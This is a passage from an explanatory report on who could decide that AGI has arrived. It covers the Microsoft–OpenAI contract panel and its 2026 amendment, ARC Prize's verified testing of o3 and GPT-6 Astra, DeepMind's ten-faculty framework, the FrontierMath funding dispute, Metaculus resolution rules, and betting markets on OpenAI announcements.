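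Most of what Microsoft had did not depend on the panel. It kept its shares and its licence through 2032, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A panel verdict would therefore have hurt Microsoft far less than a decision by OpenAI's board under the 2019 clause, which could reportedly have ended Microsoft's access.

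Under the published terms, only OpenAI could start the process; neither Microsoft nor the panel could. The panel's review protected Microsoft from a premature declaration that could have saved OpenAI money, but it did not address the concern that OpenAI might build an AGI without disclosing it.

The same agreement let OpenAI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models "meet requisite capability criteria". Someone also has to judge what a model can do under this term, but the companies did not publish the criteria or say who would judge.

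### What the companies left out

The October announcement had one sentence on how the panel would work. It gave no definition of AGI and no details about who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them, what access they would have to OpenAI's models, how long they could take, or whether either company could appeal. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI declined to give more details when asked.

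On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own arrangement had not changed, including the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it.

This confirmed that the contract contained a definition, though the companies did not quote it. It could have been the 2019 wording, the $100 billion test, a combination of the two or something newer. In the week after the October deal, The Decoder had complained that there was no clear definition of AGI. After February, it was more accurate to complain that the public couldn't read the definition.

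In their announcements from October to April, the companies named no members of the panel and mentioned no declaration for it to check. The panel may never have been formed.

### The April 2026 amendment

OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on April 27, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and stop sooner only if they reached the total cap. Neither AGI nor the panel appears in the announcement.

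Willison concluded that, "as far as I can tell", the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. This is surely right for the payments and the exclusivity, because the payments are due regardless of technological progress and the exclusive right has already ended. It is less certain for the research rights. OpenAI did not mention them in April, so the October provision may still be in force and the panel could still have a function. The same is true of the limits on Microsoft's computing power, which depended on a declaration.

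OpenAI gave general reasons for the amendment, saying it wanted to simplify the partnership and give both companies more flexibility and predictability. The companies may have lost faith in the panel, or decided that a fixed date was easier to work with than a verdict on AGI. They also traded other terms. OpenAI got a cap on its payments and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider, while Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share and could now count on receiving one until 2030 or until the payments reached the cap. The companies may have given up the panel's powers as part of that trade, without either having formed a view on whether the panel would have worked.

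By the time the public could read the 2019 definition, in May, Microsoft's exclusive rights no longer existed for it to end.

### The case for a contract panel

The main advantage of a panel is that both companies consent to it before they know how it will rule, which makes it harder for the loser to complain afterwards. Two companies that cannot agree on a definition of AGI may still be able to agree on people they would trust to recognise it. Businesses often settle more ordinary questions this way, for instance when a buyer and a seller name an accountant to decide the final price of a company.

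A contract also makes the criterion harder to change. Anthropic could revise its own threshold for automated research as its models approached it, whereas OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change the contractual definition of AGI. OpenAI's leaders like to keep their definitions open. Altman and Pachocki said in 2025 that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. A company that sets its criterion when it claims success is almost certain to meet it. OpenAI could not have done this with AGI under the Microsoft contract, because the definition was already signed and a panel had to decide whether it was met.

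A panel might also be better suited than a court to judge what an AI system can do. Its members could be people who already know how a test harness affects a model's score, which a judge would have to learn from each side's paid witnesses. The panel could also examine confidential models in private. Litigation tends to make documents public, as happened when the two companies' 2019 contract became an exhibit.

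Even people who disliked the details saw some sense in having outside judges. The Verge argued that one company shouldn't declare AGI without outside input, because the announcement could have large effects, particularly in financial markets. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier been dismissive of companies that declare their own AGI milestones, and a panel would at least answer that objection.

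TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* found the arrangement reassuring because it meant "at least some outside checks" on OpenAI's models. That is fair if the alternative is OpenAI's board deciding alone. The article also suggested that the deal turned AGI from a buzzword into a formal, technical milestone. That claim is much harder to accept, because nobody outside the deal could read the definition.

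### The case against

Expertise in AI does not by itself give a panel a criterion for AGI. Suppose the members had to apply the 2019 wording to a system that outperforms people in occupations that employ 40% of workers and pay 55% of all wages. The system would do "most economically valuable work" if the panel measured work by wages, but not if it measured work by the number of workers. The panel would also have to decide whether manual work counts, and whether the system must beat the average worker or a good one. Each choice would be the panel's opinion about what the contract ought to mean, not a finding about the system, and any of them could have ended OpenAI's payments.

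The choice of experts also depends on the criterion. The $100 billion test needs people who can forecast profits, and the 2019 wording needs people who understand the labour market. AI researchers would be the natural choice for a test of cognitive ability, but neither criterion is such a test. Outsiders would therefore have learned little from a published list of distinguished names unless the companies also published what those people had to decide.

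The panel's independence is similarly hard to assess without knowing how its members would be appointed. If OpenAI chose every member, the panel might be little more independent than OpenAI's board. If OpenAI and Microsoft each chose one member and those two chose a third, the third would decide whenever the others disagreed. Many of the people who know enough to judge a leading AI model have probably worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor. And if the panel had to rely on OpenAI's test results, it would lack independent evidence for verifying the company's declaration.

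The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake were still "the ones making the call". A defender could answer that this was the companies' own business, because the panel's verdict would have moved money and rights between the two of them, and they would bear the consequences of choosing a poor definition or a biased judge. For a purely commercial question, this is a good answer. Philosophers and the public would not need to agree that the system was really an AGI, because the contract would use the word only as a label for whatever condition the companies had chosen.

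But the effects would have reached beyond the two companies. In their February statement, they confirmed that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's stateless APIs, which keep no memory from one request to the next. This included requests that came through OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. Under the October terms, that exclusivity lasted only until AGI, so Amazon had a commercial interest in the verdict, but the published terms gave it no say.

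Investors and governments would have been in a similar position. Many people would have taken an announcement that independent experts had confirmed AGI as a finding about the technology, even if the panel had applied a test of profits. They would have had no way to check which test the panel had used, or to appeal its decision.

Anyone relying on the panel would also have had to trust the companies to keep it. Each company needed the other's consent to change any part of the contract, but they didn't need anyone else's. In April 2026 they agreed to make the payments independent of AGI.

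## The view that a verified test score should decide

If the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned had ever met, its members would have had to argue about what "most economically valuable work" means. A test score avoids most of that argument. An organisation writes a set of problems, keeps them secret, runs the model on them and publishes the percentage the model solved. Anyone who repeats the run should get about the same number, whatever they think AGI is.

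The problems have to be secret because a model can do well on a problem from its training data without being able to solve a new one. OpenAI suspected that this explained Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and had to build a new version of the test. It also helps if someone other than the developer runs the test, since a developer could choose settings that favor its model and publish only the good results.

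The best-known organisation that runs such a test is the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to maintain Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles and write new ones. When ARC Prize announced its verification programme in November 2025, it noted that companies often quote ARC-AGI scores at product launches and when they raise money. But the scores that companies report themselves come from different tasks and prompts, so they are not comparable.

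In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find this easy, so a developer whose model fails can't blame the questions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and each task in the second was solved by at least two members of the public.

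### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize divides its tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it has to send to the outside companies whose servers run the models. Those companies must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It uses the third, fully private set for its public competition, and only a few trusted parties can see those tasks.

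To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. In the first version of the test, the public tasks are easier, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the public tasks are harder, so a leak would instead widen the gap by raising the semi-private score further above the public one.

ARC Prize runs the tests itself, with software that anyone can inspect. By default, the model can't search the web or run code. ARC Prize tests each setting once. It reports what the run cost at the developer's retail prices, because more computing power can often raise a model's score. It must publish the result within 30 days of the model's release or, if the model is already public, within 30 days of finishing the test. Sponsors cannot delay publication.

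Not every developer can get a verified score. ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and a commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month to qualify. ARC Prize reasons that a company with that many paying customers has to make its model good at many things, so it has less to gain from tuning the model to one set of puzzles. Smaller developers can post scores on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not normally verify. It makes exceptions for outstanding open-source entries if they score about as well on the hidden tasks as on the public ones.

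A "verified" score is one that ARC Prize measured and published after running a particular model, with a particular harness and reasoning setting, on tasks it keeps from the public. A panel of academics reviews the method, but not each result. If a developer has targeted the hidden tasks or manipulated a result, ARC Prize can withdraw the score and ban the developer from future testing. The verification process does not set the score at which a system would count as an AGI.

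### The o3 preview

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to a launch event in December 2024 to present the results of o3, a new reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written by Chollet, reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts at each task, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computing power. Earlier progress had been slow, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

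OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. ARC Prize publishes those tasks for people to use, and the model still had to solve hidden ones, so this was not cheating. But Chollet's own definition of intelligence takes into account how much practice a system has had, so by that definition the training makes the 87.5% score less impressive. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training and could not tell how much difference it made.

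The reported costs also changed. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) quoted $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public tasks in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize now gives $66,772 for the same run, because in March 2025 it recalculated using the price of a more expensive model. It recalculated again in December 2025, at $80 per million tokens (the chunks of text that developers charge for), but it seems not to have updated the $66,772 figure. At that price, the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880.

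The choice of price determines whether the 75.7% run on the hidden tasks fell within ARC Prize's leaderboard limit of $10,000 per run. The same run would have cost about $20,000 at the March 2025 price, but it cost $2,680 at the December 2025 price.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had already tested. In *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize reported that the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It scored below 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI said the public version had less computing power for each answer and had been adjusted for chat and other products.

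On the high setting, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 hidden tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier tasks. On the medium setting, it counted the seven missing answers as wrong. Both decisions look sensible, but both required judgment. If ARC Prize had also counted the missing answers as wrong on high, the score would have been about 30%, less than on either of the lower settings.

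Both sets of scores were correct, but they came from different systems. Suppose a contract in 2024 had given a company new rights once an OpenAI model got a verified score of 85% on ARC-AGI-1. The company would have gained those rights when the preview was tested, although customers couldn't buy that model and the version released to them four months later did much worse. ARC Prize had avoided this problem in its own competition by requiring an efficient, open-source system to score 85% for the grand prize. Anyone who relies on a test score has to specify which system must achieve it and at what cost.

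### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it.

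Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI complained about the harness that ARC Prize used for these games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, although it had completed the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

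OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the start. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways and published the results on September 3, 2026. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the semi-private games:

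| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

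The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the Standard harness, it also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. That may be a real quirk of the model or chance, and one run per setting is too few to tell. Each of the twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the cap in ARC Prize's testing policy, and ARC Prize does not explain the exception.

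ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare models from different developers, calling it an "apples-to-apples comparison". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9% mistakenly compared GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness with Astra on the adapter. The Next Web acknowledges having made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump.

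It is less clear which score is better for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize's policy is to test humans and AI systems the same way as far as possible, and a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking two moves ago. The adapter preserves Astra's reasoning, so it seems the fairer test on that ground. ARC Prize responds that deciding what to write down is part of the challenge, and that a future AGI should be able to win on the Standard harness. ARC Prize also cannot read the preserved reasoning, so it knows less about how Astra got its 99.9%.

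Memory is easier to justify than other kinds of help. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built a maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the system they are compared with.

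Other companies have since claimed similar gains with other models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which has a verified score of 30.16%, got 99.95% with the company's own harness. Strands Agents was measuring its own product, and the score is not verified. If it is accurate, a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence that Astra is exceptional than it first appeared.

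OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, meaning that the test has no room left to measure improvement. That is true of one column of the table. The Next Web reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the adapter score at maximum effort. OpenAI instead published the best of the six adapter results.

ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. People who announced that Astra was an AGI could cite the score ARC Prize had verified, but ARC Prize had not endorsed their conclusion.

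### A keeper that can only say "not yet"

Chollet wrote in his 2024 post on o3 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, a fundraising page, similarly states that "we do not have AGI" as long as people can do tasks that AI cannot.

A test keeper can use this condition to show that a system is not an AGI by finding a single task that people find easy and the system fails. Chollet did this with o3, which failed such puzzles even with the largest amount of computing power. But no test can show that the condition has been met. If a system solves every task that ARC Prize has written, there may be no harder ones left to write, or the staff may not have thought of them yet, and they could try for another year without finding out which.

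A test keeper that follows Chollet's condition responds to a perfect score by writing a new test. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to last at least three, but Astra reached 99.9% on the adapter in the year the test came out. ARC Prize has repeatedly denied that any score would count as AGI, so it would be unfair for critics to accuse it of moving the goalposts when it writes a new test.

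ARC Prize's plans for the next test raise a more serious difficulty. It is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, an AI system's ability to improve itself. Few ordinary people would find such tasks easy. A system that failed them might still match a regular human at everything a regular human can do, so the failure would not count against it under Chollet's condition. ARC Prize could keep saying "not yet" for the reason it has given so far only if it kept finding tasks that are easy for people.

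Other people can still use ARC Prize's scores to settle a question they have defined themselves. Two companies could write into a contract that a payment ends when a model scores 95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. ARC Prize could then tell them whether a model had reached that score, which Astra has not. But the companies would have chosen the test, the harness and the pass mark, and those choices are most of what people dispute about AGI.

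### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

A puzzle test covers only a small part of what people can do. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework by Burnell and colleagues that is meant to cover the rest. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

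Each faculty would have several tasks in different formats, so that a system could not do well by mastering one kind of question. The system's result would be its rank among adults who did the same tasks. ARC Prize also collects human results, but uses them to check that people can solve its tasks and to measure how many moves they need. This proposal would instead score systems against the human results, so the test would still be useful after a system first got everything right.

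A profile of ten percentiles also shows weaknesses that a single total, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues calculate, can hide. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on any one faculty as a significant weakness, one that would probably leave the system unable to do some things most people can.

The researchers don't say which profile would amount to AGI, though they describe some candidates. A system might beat the median on all ten faculties, which is a higher bar than matching an average person because very few people are above the median at everything. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (2 multiplied by itself ten times). People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share would be larger, but such a system would still be more of an all-rounder than most of the adults in the sample. Even if a system reached the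 99th percentile on everything, the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

Tools also make scores harder to interpret. A system that can search the internet will do well on a test of historical facts, but its score will reflect how well it searches, not what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution and think evaluators must consider the problem test by test. Evaluators would also need to report how uncertain each score is, since the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task. ARC Prize's single runs don't measure that uncertainty.

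Because the existing benchmarks fall short, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Their plan calls for an outside auditor, but they do not name one. Google DeepMind builds some of the models that people would want to test, so its framework could hardly settle a dispute about AGI without an outside auditor.

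### Who pays the keepers

Chollet and Knoop paid for everything at ARC Prize in 2024, so there was little reason to doubt its independence at first. It has since taken money from the industry it tests. In November 2025 it announced five AI labs as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3, and it has listed Google and xAI among its supporters. Google's gift of $100,000 is the largest amount shown in one published list of donors, but the list gives no amount for the venture capital firm a16z.

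The policy gives sponsors no access to the hidden tasks and no say over which models ARC Prize tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members must disclose any interest in a lab and stay out of decisions about testing it. The policy also rules out "any special influence" over the development of the benchmarks. That last rule is hard to reconcile with the benefits that ARC Prize has advertised to donors in *Contribute to Open AI Progress*. Some donors may join advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future tests, and large donors may get an invitation to join the board.

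Testing is also expensive for a small nonprofit. At retail prices, the twelve runs in the Astra table together cost about $358,000, more than three times Google's gift. ARC Prize accepts free use of models from the labs it tests, and it thanked OpenAI for credits that helped pay for its tests of the released o3. Without such credits, it might not be able to afford testing the most expensive models, which are the most likely to prompt a claim of AGI.

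ARC Prize has been close to OpenAI in other ways. It took part in the launch of o3 and said it looked forward to designing future tests with OpenAI and others. OpenAI's announcement of Astra included praise from ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who called it the best model his organisation had ever tested. The results may well justify the praise, but appearing in a developer's advertising makes it harder for others to trust a tester's next verdict.

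The founders, Chollet and Knoop, have a different sort of interest because both are part of Ndea, an AI research company. The rule on conflicts covers interests in a lab whose models ARC Prize tests, so it would not require them to stand aside when ARC Prize tests Ndea's potential competitors. A low score for another lab could conceivably help Ndea, just as a high score could please a sponsor.

There is no sign that any of this has changed a result. ARC Prize published o3's low scores days after the model's release, in a post that also thanked OpenAI for the credits. It also published Astra's 62.7% beside the 99.9%, on the day OpenAI would most have wanted people to see only the higher score.

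FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows what can happen when a sponsor has more control. The research organisation Epoch AI created it with funding from OpenAI and announced it in November 2024. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score with o3. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint by a contractor on the project, claimed that most contractors had believed the problems and answers would stay fully private. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI had access to them and used them for validation.

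Epoch AI confirmed much of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the questions and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them did not know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu as saying "we should have pushed harder" for openness from the start.

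In its defence, Epoch AI pointed out that it could test any model on the problems and publish the results without OpenAI's approval. It also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders could not check, and a verbal promise is weak protection for a test that companies use to advertise their models.

A developer can also benefit from having the answers without training on them. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model that are equally good at mathematics, and it tests them all on the problems. Some will do better by luck. If it releases the version with the highest score, the published result will exaggerate the model's ability, even though no version was trained on the solutions. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3, but anyone who can grade models against the answers can do it.

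The 50 problems with withheld solutions are a good remedy, because Epoch AI can compare a model's score on them with its score on the rest. But the set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's record, and Epoch AI was still finalising it when it later published its explanation. The arrangement also disadvantaged other developers, because OpenAI could study most of the test in advance and Epoch AI could not share the questions and answers with them without OpenAI's written agreement.

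## The view that rules written in advance should decide

ARC Prize can fairly replace a test that a model has passed, because it never promised that a pass would settle whether the model is AGI. People who write forecasting questions do make that promise. They publish each question with a resolution rule that says what will count as AGI and who will decide unclear cases. When someone proposes that a system qualifies, the judge only has to compare it with the rule.

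The main argument for this approach is that nobody can change the threshold after seeing whether a model meets it. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research as its models approached it, and Microsoft and OpenAI could change their confidential definition whenever they both wanted to. By contrast, a forecasting question is public from the first day. Hundreds or thousands of people may have staked points or money on its exact wording, and some of them will complain loudly if anyone changes it. A written rule also lets people who disagree about what AGI is predict and check the same thing, such as when a machine will pass a particular exam.

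### Metaculus's two questions

The best-known rules are on Metaculus, a site where forecasters compete for points instead of money. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, wrote *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A single system has to meet four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person is supposed to find easy:

- **Conversation.** It must reliably pass a Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains, the silver prize requires a machine to convince judges that the human is the AI.
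- **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical question asks what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- **Mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
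- **Learning a game.** It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The rule also requires the system to be "unified", to keep a developer from passing by bundling four separate programs. For example, the system should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

Either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developer can settle the question. If people dispute the result, Aguirre, who wrote the question, chooses two AI experts "in good faith" and the three vote. No money depends on his vote, but he is not indifferent to the subject. He helped found the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

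An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the same four criteria to define AGI itself. Metaculus later kept the criteria but changed the label to "weakly general AI". No forecaster lost points because of the change, but anyone who had planned to announce AGI when the question resolved would have had to reconsider, since people's views of what a criterion proves can change even when the criterion was set in advance.

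In August 2020 the site added a harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It also requires one unified system to do four things:

- **Conversation.** It must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying hard to expose the machine.
- **Robotics.** Given suitable robot hardware and ordinary written instructions, it must assemble a detailed model car.
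- **Knowledge.** It must score at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam and 90% on average.
- **Programming.** It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A copy of this rule on Manifold, where people bet play money, resolves the question by whichever of three events happens first. Two are the same as before, a demonstration and a developer's confident, credible statement. The third is a majority vote of a special committee, again made up of the author and two experts he selects. On a literal reading, the committee could announce that AGI had arrived even if no system had assembled the car. The rule is less clear on whether the committee could stop a developer's statement from settling the question, because it doesn't assign anyone to judge whether the statement is credible.

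Metaculus still listed both questions as open on July 26, 2026. The middle forecast was August 2028 for the easier question, about weakly general AI, and October 2032 for the harder one. A system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would resolve only the easier question.

### When a rule gets old

The Loebner Prize is no longer useful as a standard. Its organisers last held the contest in 2019 and never awarded the silver prize. A system has to pass a test "of the type that would win" this discontinued prize, so somebody has to decide what that type is.

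Metaculus's administrators worked out what the test required by looking at transcripts of old contests. The judges in those contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, so the administrators concluded that the test must be adversarial and the judges reasonably well informed. This reading is sensible, but they supplied it after people had begun forecasting.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this criterion was the hardest of the four because it was the only adversarial one. A judge can look for new weaknesses as machines improve, while an exam stays the same. A judge could also expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids. The refusal would reveal that it was a machine without showing anything about its intelligence, and the rule does not account for this.

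Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different models, so even if he was right about each, none of them had met the rule.

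His count is also generous. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 got at most 89.7% on the original Winograd questions, just under the threshold. GPT-4 did well enough on SAT mathematics, but outsiders can't check whether its training data included fewer than ten SAT exams, and data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more. A strict judge might therefore reject every leading commercial model on this criterion, however good it was at mathematics. Forecasters who expect the question to resolve soon must be assuming that the judges will overlook this limit or that some developer will train a model specially to meet it.

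The *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion limits a system to 100 hours of practice. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when OpenAI had GPT-3 and Google DeepMind had Agent57, which learned to play dozens of Atari games. But neither system could do what the other did, and Agent57 needed far more than 100 hours of practice. The limit tests how fast a system learns, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. If a judge waived it because Agent57 was impressive, the criterion would lose most of its purpose.

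Someone also has to run the test. OpenAI and its competitors gain little from proving that a new model can learn a 1984 video game under Metaculus's conditions, and they would have to disclose a lot about how they trained it. The Metaculus question could therefore stay open for years after a system can meet all its criteria.

The forecasts may already reflect this. In late October 2025, the middle estimate on Anthony's question was October 2027. Nine months later, after very fast progress in AI, the estimate had moved ten months further away. Forecasters may have moved it without expecting less capable machines, because they concluded that the remaining criteria were harder than they looked or that nobody would bother to test them.

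### Betting on what OpenAI announces

A market can avoid most of these problems by taking bets on what a company will announce, because the judge then doesn't need to know anything about AI. The three rules below differ mainly in whose statements count. Kalshi is an American exchange for bets on events, and Polymarket is its largest rival.

| Site | What makes the answer "yes" | What settles a doubt |
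|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by December 31, 2029 | "Outcome verified from OpenAI" |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI before 2027 | Reporting from several sources, then a vote of token holders |
| Manifold | OpenAI or a top executive claims in 2025 to have achieved AGI | The person who created the market |

Solflare, a reseller, gives the Kalshi wording on its page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which also offers earlier deadlines. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* describes the Polymarket arrangement and notes that the arrangement has no rule for settling conflicts between sources.

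These markets leave the decision to the developer. Kalshi's rule would seem to require it to pay if OpenAI announced that it had achieved AGI, even if the claim were obviously false. The prices therefore depend on OpenAI's reasons for making or avoiding the announcement as well as on its technology. In a discussion under Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one trader thought a claim unlikely because OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits first. Another replied that OpenAI only had to make the claim, whether or not it was true.

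It can be hard to tell whether a company has announced AGI, as remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, showed in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch of Astra he predicted people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to that model. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, citing Axios, reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He also told the audience, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

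Brockman's statement would probably have been enough under Manifold's rule if the rule had covered 2026, because it named him as an executive whose claim would count. The answer is less obvious under Kalshi's rule, because he was speaking at a company event but presented the view as his own, which is not clearly an announcement by OpenAI. On Polymarket, a trader who wanted a "yes" could cite the Live Science headline as evidence of how the press had understood him.

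Four days later, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still included a question about what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027, so Brockman's words had apparently not ended the betting. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he had just written that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. His post was much plainer than anything Brockman had said, but it couldn't settle a question about what OpenAI would announce.

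A rule that relies on one source also depends on that source being updated on time and not tampered with. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a market that used a government website to determine when a US government shutdown ended. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the site did not change until the next day, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. In another case, someone allegedly edited an online map of the war in Ukraine to change the outcome of a bet that relied on it.

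When a prediction market is settled by an OpenAI announcement, OpenAI employees are the people best placed to influence that announcement. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are scrambling to stop their employees from using confidential information to bet on such markets, and that bets on one recent OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. An employee who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can profit from that information. An employee who helps write the launch statement could also influence the outcome of a bet by including the word AGI.

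### When token holders decide

Polymarket leaves its disputes to UMA, a separate crypto project. An approved proposer posts an answer and a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a short period, typically two hours, it stands. A challenger must also post a deposit, and if the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote on the answer. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side lose a little of their stake.

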